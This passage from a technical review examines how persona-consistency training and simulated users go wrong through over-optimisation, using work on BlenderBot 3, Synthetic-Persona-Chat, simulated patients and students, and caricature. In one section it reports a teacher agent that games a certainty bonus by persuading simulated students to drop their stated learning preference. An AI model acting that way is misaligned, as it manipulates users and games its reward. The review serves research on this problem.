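GOLD had the highest consistency and the lowest quality. Several users complained that the GOLD bot ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead, and some said the chat felt almost scripted. The other bots also drew complaints about too much persona, but fewer. Only the original BlenderBot 3 drew several complaints about too little persona.

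As with Saggar and colleagues' ratings, a bot could score well on consistency by reciting the facts in its persona. GOLD's score of 4.30 is therefore stronger evidence that training increased the rewarded behaviour than that it made the bot a more believable character.

An automatic test barely distinguished the two methods. Each model ranked 31 possible replies for each of 542 dialogues, and the human's actual reply came first 37.5% of the time with GOLD and 37.6% with VaRMI, up from 26.6% for the original model. An online entailment reward based on Song and colleagues' work made no significant difference. Every human reply in this test expresses the persona, so a model always loses a point for preferring a neutral reply, and the test can't detect whether a model expresses its persona too much.

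### Too much persona or a damaged model?

These results look like over-optimisation, but the numbers are weak. GOLD's fall in quality has a t-statistic of

0.43 / √[(1.03² + 1.17²) / 30] ≈ 1.5,

and the usual 5% threshold is about 2. GOLD's gain in consistency passes that threshold, at about 2.2. Neither of VaRMI's gains does, at about 0.5 for quality and 1.0 for consistency.

After adjusting the scores for harsh and lenient raters, Shea and Yu report that VaRMI significantly improved quality, from 3.18 to 3.35, while GOLD scored 2.72. Neither change is significant if the standard deviations, which are between 0.26 and 0.28, describe the uncertainty in each bot's average. If they describe the spread of individual ratings instead, GOLD's fall is even clearer than VaRMI's gain. On either reading, the evidence that GOLD made the chats worse is at least as strong as the evidence that VaRMI improved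 them.

Even if the fall is real, too much persona may not be the cause. Shea and Yu tracked the models' loss on 5,000 dialogues kept out of training. Loss is higher when a model gives the recorded replies a lower probability. As intended, VaRMI lowered the loss on good replies and nearly doubled it on contradictory ones. GOLD raised the loss on both, though more on contradictory replies. Because GOLD was supposed to make good replies more likely, this suggests that the training may have done some general damage. GOLD's weights also varied about twice as much as VaRMI's relative to their average, which tends to make training less stable.

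A higher loss doesn't have to mean worse conversation. GOLD gives unlikely replies almost no weight, so their probability can fall while the most likely replies stay fluent. The published chats fit this explanation better than general damage to the model. In the two GOLD chats that Shea and Yu print in full, the bot's sentences are mostly grammatical, but they do more to express its persona than to carry on the conversation. Both bots state all five of their persona facts in the three messages after the greeting. One, playing a Catholic nurse who loves pizza, says it goes to confession "Every time i eat pizza." The other, asked what there is to do in Florida, answers that there are a lot of drama books to read.

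Two chats are too few to establish a rate, and users saw the persona before they wrote their comments, which may have made them more likely to notice it. A count of persona mentions in all 90 chats would be better evidence. Ratings from several stages of GOLD's training would also help, by showing whether quality first rose and then fell.

VaRMI used the same rewards and replies, so the reward doesn't necessarily make conversation worse. Shea and Yu suggest that the best level of consistency in a short chat may be close to VaRMI's 3.97, in which case GOLD overshot it. With only three bots, it's hard to separate this explanation from other differences between the methods, including VaRMI's learning rate, which was twice as high. VaRMI also didn't eliminate the fixation. One VaRMI bot kept mentioning ice cream until the user objected. It apologised and promised to be more careful, but when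 the user asked what colour to wear to a party, it replied, "What color is the ice cream?"

### Raising consistency in other ways

Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, raised consistency without retraining the chatbot at all. They added an imaginary listener that tries to guess, after each word, which of three personas the speaker has. The chatbot's new probability for each word is proportional to

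P(word) × L^α,

where P(word) is its original probability and L is the listener's probability for the correct persona. This is tilting again, with ln L as the reward and α as the strength of the optimisation. A word that would suit all three personas equally well gains nothing, so the method favours words that give the speaker away.

With Hugging Face's ConvAI2 model, the average consistency rating rose from 0.53 to 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1. The rise in engagingness from 2.48 to 2.55 out of 4 could be chance, but there was no sign of a fall. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence than VaRMI that consistency can improve without making replies less engaging, since three judges rated each of 250 test cases. However, the judges rated single replies, so they couldn't have noticed a bot that returned to its persona in every message.

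The strength of the optimisation mattered here too. In one example, the persona is a construction worker with five cats. With α at 0, the chatbot says that it is a construction worker and is going to be a vet. At 2 it sticks to construction, and at 8 it says it builds houses for its cats. At 10 it produces "construction workers earn 5 cats so building houses affords us special pets." In this single example, which has no ratings, a stronger reward for sounding like the persona first removed an inconsistency and then made the sentence incoherent.

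In *You Impress Me*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) rewarded a chatbot for bringing out both speakers' personas. They had it talk to a fixed copy of itself in 2,000 short conversations. Half the reward's weight was for what they call mutual persona perception, and the rest was for natural language and coherence. The chatbot earned points when its own line matched its persona, and also when the partner's later lines matched the partner's persona. Points for the partner's lines halved with each line that passed. For instance, if the chatbot asked about hobbies and the partner's answer was worth one point, the question earned half a point.

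Adding the persona reward to the other two slightly raised word overlap with human replies, from an F1 of 18.4 to 19.1. Crowdworkers gave the finished chatbot 2.62 out of 4, compared with 2.02 for Lost in Conversation and 1.96 for Hugging Face's model. But only replies that were also consistent with the persona could get the top mark, so the ratings partly measured what the training had rewarded. The crowdworkers also didn't rate a version without the persona reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed.

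Liu and colleagues also report that simulated conversations could fall into loops after a lot of training, and that the chatbot sometimes asked redundant questions. They suspect they weighted the parts of the reward badly. The redundant questions are a predictable result of rewarding the chatbot for its partner's answers, although no one counted them. Rewarding attention to the partner can therefore make a chatbot less self-absorbed but also lead it to ask too many questions.

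### When a simulated person should say less

A simulator that volunteers its persona too easily also causes problems when used to train or test another system. *Aiming to Know You Better Perhaps Makes Me a More Engaging Dialogue Partner* (Zemlyanskiy and Sha, 2018) describes a chatbot meant to ask questions worth answering. Before each message, it tested possible lines on a simulated human and chose the one expected to reveal the most about its partner. If the simulated human responds to "Hmm... Thank you." with "I was born in Russia", the chatbot has no reason to choose a good question instead.

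Their first simulator had this fault because its design made it draw on some persona fact for every reply. They added an empty "default fact" for when no real one was relevant. To test the change, they gave the simulator one of 100 facts, sent it a single message and tried to identify the fact from its reply. When they had trained it only on PersonaChat, replies to irrelevant film lines revealed the fact about as often as replies to PersonaChat lines did. After they added film subtitles to the training data, replies to PersonaChat lines revealed it noticeably more often than replies to the other lines. The default fact therefore helped keep irrelevant persona facts out of the simulator's replies only once its training data included talk unrelated to any persona.

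Crowdworkers rated the question-choosing chatbot 4.27 out of 5 for engagement, compared with 3.73 for the same model without the simulated human. Zemlyanskiy and Sha didn't run the same test with an indiscreet simulator, so it's unclear how much discretion contributed.

Large language models have the same fault. *PANDA* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2024) named it the overuse problem, which covers both off-topic persona facts and too many facts at once. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (Shin, Lee and Lim, 2026) measured it in four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, by changing which PersonaChat facts were in the prompt. The table gives averages for cases where the partner's last message was unrelated to the persona. The overuse score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is worse.

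| Persona facts in the prompt | Overuse score | C score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| One, off-topic | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The C score was best where the models overused the persona most. With all the facts in the prompt, it was also slightly higher after irrelevant messages (0.92) than after relevant ones (0.87), so the models hardly adjusted to what the partner was talking about. The score was still 0.60 with no facts in the prompt, which may be because earlier lines in the conversation can reveal the persona.

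Shin and colleagues then reduced overuse by comparing a model's internal activity when its prompt held all the facts with its activity when the prompt held only the relevant ones, and subtracting the average difference as the model wrote. They tested this on 50 pairs of PersonaChat replies, each judged by three raters. Most of the raters preferred the adjusted reply for appropriate use of the persona in 76% of pairs, and for coherence in 68%. This is more direct evidence that too much persona makes a reply worse than the GOLD result is, because it compares versions of the same model and the adjustment targets overuse. But it doesn't show how much persona is normal. The overuse score compares a reply with the topic of the partner's last message, so it would also penalise a person who changed the subject to their own dogs.

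## Synthetic-Persona-Chat and the excess of entailment

Users of the GOLD bot complained that it ignored them and kept returning to its own persona. Simulated speakers can also agree too much, so that each line mostly repeats or endorses the one before it. The best measurements of this problem involve Synthetic-Persona-Chat, a collection of about 20,000 machine-written conversations. Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023) present it in *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*. They wanted more conversations like PersonaChat's, with fewer contradictions and irrelevant lines. They had a model write several versions of each conversation and kept the best one, rather than training the model on a reward.

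### Several drafts and a panel of judges

The generator was a language model with 24 billion parameters. Its prompt contained five example conversations with the speakers' personas, followed by a new pair of personas. The instructions were to write a natural conversation without copying the personas directly, and the model generated several candidate conversations for each pair.

The same model, given different prompts, then acted as a critic with seven judges. One judge rejected conversations that contradicted either persona, and another rejected toxic ones. The other five compared the remaining candidates in pairs, each on one quality: depth, coherence, consistency, diversity or likability. The candidate with the most votes joined the collection, which supplied examples for the next round, so the process amounts to repeated best-of-n sampling.

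Jandaghi and colleagues checked the five quality judges on 125 conversations that people had already rated. Each judge picked the better of two conversations at least 84% of the time, and the coherence judge did so 96% of the time.

After each of three rounds, they ran what they call a Turing test. Crowdworkers saw two personas and two conversations between them, one from PersonaChat and one from the generator, and had to say whether a computer had written the first, the second, both or neither. Three workers judged each of about 200 pairs, and the majority decided.

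| Round | Workers picked the generated chat as AI | Workers picked the human chat as AI | Tie (both or neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2% | 30.1% | 52.7% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 49.0% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 35.2% | 56.0% |

Jandaghi and colleagues emphasise the losing rate (the first column), which fell by about half over the three rounds. A model with 540 billion parameters scored 11.5% after a single round, so two further rounds of selection helped the small model more than the extra size would have.

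All the improvement came in the third round, when the workers agreed with one another least. Their agreement was 0.41 in the first round, 0.48 in the second and 0.22 in the third, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The improvement is probably real, however, because a separate test of conversations between new, machine-written personas gave a similar losing rate of 8.0% with better agreement (0.56).

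### Entailment between consecutive turns

In the March 2026 version of *Eval4Sim*, Bao and colleagues used a Dialogue NLI classifier to label consecutive turns in two parts of this collection, one that reuses PersonaChat's personas and one with machine-written personas. For comparison, they labelled 1,000 PersonaChat conversations and 1,439 casual human dialogues from three other datasets. They also prompted eight open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, without a critic, to write chats between PersonaChat characters. The table includes three of these models.

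| Conversations | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Messages per chat | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat (human) | 15.7% | 79.6% | 4.7% | 15.6 | 11.7 |
| Other casual dialogues (human) | 17% | 81% | 2% | – | – |
| Qwen3 30B, prompted | 23.2% | 73.6% | 3.1% | 32.3 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 27.1% | 69.4% | 3.5% | 35.2 | 20.1 |
| Synthetic-Persona-Chat, PersonaChat personas | 39.4% | 57.0% | 3.4% | 27.6 | 11.1 |
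| Qwen3 14B, prompted | 42.4% | 53.2% | 3.9% | 31.3 | 22.3 |
| Synthetic-Persona-Chat, new personas | 45.8% | 51.9% | 2.3% | 17.4 | 13.3 |

All ten simulated collections had more entailment than either human one. The two human collections had almost the same rate, about 16%, so the human level does not seem to depend on PersonaChat's task, in which workers played characters, which might have made them write unusually.

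With excess entailment, a conversation between the baker and the nurse might go like this. The baker says, "I love spending time with my two dogs." The nurse replies, "I love spending time with dogs too! They're great company." The baker says, "They really are great company. I love coming home to them." The nurse answers, "Coming home to a dog is the best." Each line is friendly and relevant, but after four messages they have learned almost nothing about each other. A real nurse might have answered the first line by asking who walks the dogs when the baker is on nights.

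Jandaghi and colleagues print a sample conversation from their collection that is much like this. Eight of its 23 messages contain the word "too", as the speakers discover that they both love music, classic rock, each other's favourite bands, concerts and skiing. They end by arranging to ski together that weekend, although one speaker's persona includes "I am unsociable."

Most of what the classifier detects is probably agreement of this kind. Its developer, zayn1111, reports in *deberta-v3-dnli* that it correctly labelled 95% of the human-checked Dialogue NLI test pairs. But none of the pairs Welleck and colleagues built are consecutive turns, so this figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles a reply such as "I love skiing too".

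The percentages also depend on the labelling rule. Under the looser rule in *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*, human conversation would score close to 100%, and developers would have good reason to want a high rate.

Another result suggests that the synthetic conversations are unusually predictable. Jandaghi and colleagues trained the same small model on each dataset and measured its perplexity.

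| Trained on | Perplexity on PersonaChat | Perplexity on Synthetic-Persona-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | 122.5 | – |
| Synthetic-Persona-Chat | 1,032 | 5.2 |

Another model, trained to pick the real next line from a list, was right 64% of the time with synthetic chats and 14% of the time with PersonaChat's. Jandaghi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the synthetic conversations are more coherent, but the next line would also be easy to predict if the speakers followed a formula. On human lines, the perplexity of the model trained on synthetic chats was more than eight times that of the model trained on human chats, so the patterns it had learned helped little in predicting what people say next. The two datasets had a similar range of topics, with 27 broad topics in each, though Synthetic-Persona-Chat had somewhat fewer narrow ones.

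### What a reward for entailment would do

Tilting gives a rough idea of the size of the shift. Suppose a simulator produces the three labels at PersonaChat's rates. A developer then sets β to 3 and rewards each pair of turns with 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, the values Bao and colleagues use in their coherence score.

| Label | Human share | Reward | exp(3 × reward) | Product | Share after tilting | Observed with new personas |
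|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.157 | 1 | 20.09 | 3.153 | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Neutral | 0.796 | 0.5 | 4.48 | 3.567 | 52.7% | 51.9% |
| Contradiction | 0.047 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.047 | 0.7% | 2.3% |

The products add up to about 6.77, and the average reward after tilting is 0.73. The KL divergence from the human shares is therefore 3 × 0.73 − ln 6.77, or about 0.28 nats per pair of turns, which is modest given that tilting triples the entailment rate.

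The close match between the last two columns does not show how the corpus came about. Setting β to 3 reproduces the corpus's ratio of entailment to neutral pairs, so those two shares were bound to match closely. Only the contradictions test the formula, and the corpus has about three times as many as the formula predicts. With β at 2.8, the formula matches Qwen3 14B's ratio just as well, although Bao and colleagues only prompted that model and did not reward it for anything.

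### Did selection cause the excess?

None of the seven judges scored entailment between turns. Jandaghi and colleagues used an entailment classifier, but only to keep contradictory facts out of the same persona. If their selection raised the entailment rate, that was a side effect of favouring something else, such as coherence.

As a side effect, the judge that rejected contradictions made conversations reveal more of the speakers' personas, although it had no instruction to favour this. Readers could recover 36% of the persona facts from conversations generated with the judge, but only 23% from those generated without it.

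The same judge may have been biased towards agreement. Its prompt included examples of conversations to accept and reject. In one rejected example, a speaker whose persona likes sports says they don't. In another example, a speaker claims the partner's favourite book, twin brother and short height as their own, and this is accepted because both people could have them. Saying "me too" was therefore a safer way to pass than expressing a dislike.

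But selection would have had to be very strong to produce the whole excess from a human starting point. A chat of 17 messages has 16 consecutive pairs, of which about 2.5 would be entailments at PersonaChat's rate and 7.3 at the rate of the chats with new personas. If the labels were independent, a critic that cared only about entailment would have to pick the most entailing of about 300 human-like chats to reach that average. Over three rounds, seven candidates per round would be enough, provided that the generator reproduced each round's winners perfectly. The real critic was judging other qualities, so the generator's first drafts probably had too much entailment already. (Human chats may vary more than this calculation assumes, which would reduce the number needed.)

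Jandaghi and colleagues' own comparisons support the same conclusion. They generated one round of conversations without the five quality judges and had language models rate the results. The ratings below are, in order, for coherence, from 1 to 5, and for whether the speakers are consistent in what they tell each other, as a percentage.

| Conversations | Coherence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat (human) | 2.51 | 3.5 |
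| One round, without the quality judges | 2.99 | 43.5 |
| One round, with all the judges | 3.00 | 50.4 |
| Final collection | 3.00 | 64.3 |

Nearly all of the difference in coherence appeared without the quality judges. For consistency, the judges and the later rounds account for about a third of the gap between the human conversations and the final collection. Neither rating measures entailment, and real people scored 3.5 for consistency, which casts some doubt on that rating. Still, the most likely explanation is that the generator wrote unusually smooth conversations from the start and selection made them somewhat smoother.

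Qwen3 14B is stronger evidence that selection is unnecessary, since it reached 42.4% with no critic. The other seven prompted models ranged from 21.7% to 32.5%, well below both parts of Synthetic-Persona-Chat. Selection may not explain that gap, because those models also differ from Jandaghi and colleagues' generator in age, training and prompt.

Length may account for some of the excess. Chats averaged at least 25 messages in every simulated collection except the one with new personas, and fewer than 16 in PersonaChat. Two speakers with four or five facts each will probably run out of new things to say in a chat that long, and agreeing is an easy way to continue. Most of the prompted models also wrote longer messages than people did, which leaves more to echo. The two with the longest messages, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 27B, had the highest entailment rates of the eight.

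Yet the chats with new personas, which are only slightly longer than the human ones and have similar messages, have the highest rate. For these chats, Jandaghi and colleagues paired speakers only if their personas had more than two kinds of fact in common, such as jobs or pets, because they expected common ground to make conversations more engaging. This matching probably also gave the speakers more to agree about. Speakers were not matched this way in PersonaChat or in the part of the collection that reuses its personas, yet that part still reached 39.4%.

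Running the classifier on the candidates that the critic rejected would help settle the question. If they had as much entailment as the selected candidates, selection could not have caused the excess. Comparing the three rounds would show whether the entailment rate rose as selected candidates became examples.

### How smoother chats passed for human

The crowdworkers had to guess which conversation a machine had written, so their answers depended on what they expected machine writing to look like. In the example Jandaghi and colleagues print from the test, one speaker in the human chat says they "toy with bots" on their island. They meant "boats" and correct the word a message later, midway through an answer about the weather. In the generated chat, one speaker tells the other several times that they will be a great doctor. Someone who expects a machine to garble its words could easily pick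 the human chat as the artificial one.

The workers could also read only one pair of conversations at a time. A single chat full of agreement might have been between two agreeable people. The workers would have needed to read many chats, or count how often each line echoes the last, to see that nearly everyone in the collection talks this way.

The results suggest that workers noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. If the two kinds of chat had been indistinguishable, workers who picked just one as artificial would have picked the human one about half the time. Leaving out ties, the majority picked the human chat as artificial in 64% of cases in the first round, 73% in the second and 80% in the third. By this measure, the generated chats became easier to tell apart from human ones with each round, because they increasingly seemed more human than the real ones. The trend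 is uncertain, since 50 workers judged the first round and only 11 judged the third.

Jandaghi and colleagues conclude that their collection is "more realistic than PC [PersonaChat]". But the PersonaChat conversations are real, so the result can only mean that the generated ones better fit the workers' idea of how people talk. The losing rate is itself a proxy that a simulator can over-optimise, because its best possible value is zero, while a perfect copy of human conversation would be picked out as artificial as often as the original.

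The paper acknowledges that its method cannot generate realistic but low-quality conversations, because it assumes fluent speakers and a conversation that flows perfectly without interruption. Rudeness is mostly missing too. An automatic filter flagged 53 PersonaChat conversations as strongly toxic but only one from the third round, which Jandaghi and colleagues removed. These are sensible choices for training a polite chatbot. But a developer who used the same conversations to simulate the public would be testing a system on people who never lose their temper, mistype a word or change the subject.

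## Simulated patients and students trained for consistency

Simulated speakers who agree with everything cause more serious problems when developers use them to train another system. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a teaching agent through conversations with a simulated student, and one version of the teacher learned to talk students out of their preferences. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this kind of problem by training simulated students, patients and chat partners to stick to their personas. They raised their consistency score close to its maximum but did not measure how consistent real people are.

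### The student who could be talked round

Wan and colleagues' student was a small language model, Google's Gemma 2B, with instructions to prefer either stories or hands-on activities. They wanted the teacher to discover the preference and adapt to it, so they added a bonus to its usual reward for good lessons. As the lesson went on, another model estimated the probability p of each learning style. In some versions the bonus depended on the probability of the student's true style. In another it depended only on how certain the estimate was:

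bonus = ln 2 + Σ p ln p,

with the sum running over the two styles. An even split earns nothing, and a 95% estimate earns about 0.5 even if it is wrong.

The teacher could therefore earn the bonus by making every student look like the same type. In one published lesson, the student says they love stories and games. The teacher answers, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too", and suggests experiments. The student then claims to learn best by doing things, spends the lesson modelling the circulatory system in playdough and calls it "the best class ever".

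Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared these lessons with those of a teacher trained without any bonus. The table shows how often it preferred the teacher rewarded for certainty.

| Student's preference | Better adapted to the student | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.5% | 65.5% |
| Hands-on activities | 96% | 64% |

The teacher almost always failed students who preferred stories, yet the judge usually rated its conversations with them as better. The judge's instructions for rating quality did not mention the student's preference, and a student who is delighted with everything makes any lesson look successful.

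Abdulhai and colleagues say the fault was that the teacher persuaded students to adopt a style that was easier to teach. Wan and colleagues place more blame on the rewards, since the usual reward also ignored the student's preferences. On either account, this persuasion required a pliable student, just as Lewis and colleagues' negotiators needed a pliable partner. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of AI tutoring, warns that a tutor trained against one simulator can learn shortcuts that work only on that simulator. However, a simulated student should still give way sometimes, because a real child who likes stories may also enjoy playdough.

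### Three measures of consistency

The other fault that Abdulhai and colleagues wanted to fix was that simulated patients with depression tended to be "cured" within a few turns, becoming cheerful after a little encouragement. They suspect that this comes from training chatbots to be helpful and upbeat, though they don't count how often it happens. They defined three metrics, all judged by Llama 3.1 70B:

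- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a speaker's lines that fit the persona in the prompt. The judge sees each line on its own, without the rest of the conversation.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that conflict with none of the speaker's earlier lines. The judge does not see the persona.
- Q&A consistency uses five multiple-choice questions that the judge writes about the persona. The speaker answers them at each stage of the conversation, and the score is the share of correct answers.

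The first metric is (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ), where P is the persona, rₜ is the speaker's line at turn t, T is the number of lines, and J is 1 if the line fits the persona and 0 if it does not. A patient who mentions living alone and later complains about his wife's snoring would lose a point on the second metric, but he could still get full marks on the first if the persona includes nothing about his home life.

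The metrics can also move in opposite directions. In longer conversations, two of the three models Abdulhai and colleagues tested became less consistent with their personas but more consistent with their own earlier lines. The researchers suggest that once a speaker has drifted, its new lines agree with the earlier drifted ones.

They used the prompt-to-line score as the training reward. They had three small models write conversations for the three roles, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. Next, they trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, while keeping the therapist, teacher or chat partner fixed. The training conversations contained no human speakers.

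### What the training achieved

The table gives average prompt-to-line scores across 40 new conversations per role. KTO, one of the baselines, trains the model on recorded lines labelled as good or bad.

| Role | Before training | Fine-tuning only | KTO | PPO | Gain from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
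| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all the gain for the chat partner, with reinforcement learning adding only 0.001, while the gains for students and patients came mainly from reinforcement learning. The share of patients' lines that the judge found inconsistent fell from 34% to 10%. The trained patients also stayed more consistent in long sessions. Before training, patients averaged 0.74 in conversations of 10 lines and 0.57 in conversations of 60. After training, they averaged 0.95 and 0.88.

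To check the judge, the researchers had 30 people rate lines for consistency from 1 to 6 and counted 4 or more as consistent. According to the paper's tables, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time, while people agreed with one another 73% of the time. After correcting for chance, the agreement scores were 0.55 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's text gives lower values for all four figures. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for a typical rater, but the raters often disagreed about what counts as consistent. The researchers also didn't ask them whether a line sounded like something a real patient or student would say.

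Scores on a general test of instruction following barely changed after training. GPT-4o mini also rated 10 conversations from each trained simulator on several qualities. The patients scored 80% for pursuing a consistent goal, but 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. The paper doesn't give these ratings for the untrained patients, so it is unclear whether training made the patients rigid. The low scores may not be a fault either, since a convincing patient may well be guarded and repetitive.

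### What the reward penalises

Abdulhai and colleagues trained their simulator on the prompt-to-line score and then reported the same score, from the same judge, as their main result. If the simulator learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, that would also raise its score. Song and colleagues had reduced this risk by evaluating with a second classifier.

The judge makes mistakes. In one published example, a college student who likes to connect ideas across subjects discusses Zeus with a teacher. The judge was supposed to answer "yes" if a line contradicted the student's persona. Its explanations described all five of the student's lines as fitting the persona, but it ended three of those explanations with "yes", so the conversation scored only 0.4.

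Another example is Henry, a construction manager who hides his frustration behind humour and thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. He brushes off most of the therapist's questions. When the therapist asks what he is afraid of discovering, he finally admits he worries people will find out he isn't as "put together" as he pretends to be. The judge marked this line as inconsistent because it was too vulnerable for Henry. Yet therapists often hope a guarded patient will eventually say something like this. Because the judge is given each line alone, it can't distinguish a patient who opens up after a long conversation from one who does so immediately.

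Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that real dialogue involves "people changing their minds" and that their approach "may in fact penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective".

A speaker can also get a perfect score by repeating the persona. Anaís, a social work student who loves cooking, talks about connecting people or cultures through food in all five of her lines, and the conversation scored 1.0. Unlike the C score, this metric gives no extra credit for each persona fact, so an ordinary question can score as high as a line that restates the persona. But the judge must also mark a line as inconsistent if its intention "does not align" with the persona, so restating the persona is safer, as it was under the rewards used to train BlenderBot 3. The paper uses these conversations to illustrate the scoring, so they show what the reward allows, not necessarily what the trained simulators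 did.

### How to find the human level

Without scores for human conversations, nobody can tell whether training pushed the scores past the human level. Training brought the average score closer to the human level only if that level is above the midpoint between the scores before and after training, which is 0.78 for patients, 0.80 for chat partners and 0.91 for students. Even people who never contradict themselves might score below these midpoints if the judge wrongly marks enough of their lines as inconsistent.

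Scoring real therapy transcripts with the same judge would give a human baseline for the simulated patients. Real patients have no prompt, so someone would have to write a persona for each one, using an intake interview or an earlier session, since a persona written from the transcript itself would automatically fit it. Researchers could cut each transcript at a random point, have the simulators write the patient's next line before and after training, and have the judge score those lines and the real one. This would hold the therapist's words and the stage of the conversation constant.

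The training overshot if real patients' lines score between those of the untrained and trained simulators, but not if they score higher than the trained simulator's. If it did overshoot, scoring versions saved during training would show when. Before training, scores for individual patient conversations had a standard deviation of about 0.2. If real conversations vary as much, 100 complete transcripts would be enough to estimate the human average to within about 0.04. Clinicians could also mark the changes of mood or opinion that make sense in context, to show how often the judge penalises them.

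People would also need to rate whether the simulated patients seem real. *PatientAct* (2026), which simulates therapy clients, collects separate ratings for keeping a consistent persona and for resembling a real client. Its LLM judge ranked the simulators differently from human raters, so an LLM's ratings of realism would not be enough.

### Comparing simulated students with real ones

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of line-by-line comparison for students. The researchers used about 1,900 online chats in which human tutors helped middle school students with maths. For each student turn, a simulator wrote a reply, which the researchers compared with the student's real one on seven metrics. The table shows three of them. "Same mistake" covers only turns on which the real student got something wrong.

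| Simulator | Same kind of move | Both right or both wrong | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with instructions | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on real students | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% |
| The same model, then trained on the metrics | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% |

In the last step, Scarlatos and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write several replies for each turn and trained it to prefer those with the highest average across the seven metrics. Five of the seven scores rose, mostly by very little, and one stayed the same, but the model became less likely to make the same mistake as the real student. With a smaller Llama model, the share of matching mistakes fell from 8.2% to 5.8%. Optimising an average can therefore lower one of the scores in it, although the differences are small and even a good simulator would rarely reproduce a student's exact mistake. Scarlatos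 and colleagues recommend expert human evaluation whenever developers train on such metrics.

*StudentSim* (2026) notes that teachers have found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. It trains each simulator on one real learner's records. One of its metrics is whether the simulated student answers correctly after a tutor's guidance, which favours students who accept what they are told. Abdulhai and colleagues' reward instead favours students who don't change. Real students sometimes learn from a hint and sometimes ignore it, so maximising either score could make a simulated student less realistic.

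### Caricatures and muted traits

When a persona names a social group, a simulator can stay in character by exaggerating whatever sets that group apart. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) tested GPT-4 for this kind of caricature. GPT-4 wrote forum comments and interview answers as various kinds of people, and as just "a person". A simulation counted as a caricature if it exaggerated the persona's defining features and a classifier could distinguish it from the writing of "a person" on the same topic.

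They measured exaggeration by comparing the meaning of each text with two extremes. A score of 0 means the text resembles what "a person" would write about the topic, and 1 means it resembles what the persona would write if given no topic. In the forum comments, exaggeration was greatest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. General topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones. When the topic was computers and electronics, for instance, GPT-4's nonbinary speakers wrote mainly about issues of identity.

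A judge that checked these comments only against the persona would probably find them consistent. Cheng and colleagues' method can detect the problem because it also accounts for the topic. But it compares GPT-4 with itself, so it can't show how often real nonbinary people mention their identity when they discuss computers.

Simulators can also express a trait too weakly. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of models high or low levels of five personality traits and had them debate topics such as nuclear energy. Other models then guessed the traits from the text. Three of these judges usually recognised high agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness, with accuracy above 90%, but often missed high neuroticism and extraversion. The debaters may have avoided sounding neurotic, which would fit with the cheerful patients, or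 they may have sounded neurotic without the judges noticing.

How closely GPT-4o kept to its assigned personality also depended on its conversation partner. By a word-count measure, its language matched its assigned level of agreeableness in 65% and 68% of cases with two of its partners, but in only 52% with a DeepSeek model. Bhandari and colleagues point out that people also behave differently with different partners. They scored no human debates, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o varied more or less than people do.

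### The average patient

*The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated patients with real people. It had 17 models fill in standard psychiatric questionnaires after a one-line description of how ill they were supposed to be. On the PHQ-9, respondents rate nine symptoms of depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The simulated patients overstated their illness at most severity levels.

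| Severity in the prompt | Usual range of totals | Models' median total |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 25 |

The wording may explain some of this, because a model could read "mildly depressed" as a diagnosis, which usually requires a total score of at least 10. But when two models were told only that their symptoms mildly affected daily life, they still scored above the mild range at least 94% of the time.

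The study also compared simulated patients with real respondents who had the same total score, so overall severity could not explain the differences. At totals from 15 to 24, at least 99% of simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47% to 62% of real respondents. A typical simulated patient has every symptom to a moderate degree, while a real patient may feel worthless but sleep well. Across all the questionnaires, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same totals.

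Even people faking an injury give more realistic answers than the models do. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked uninjured students to feign an injury for money and fill in a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. The students pretending to be injured answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often.

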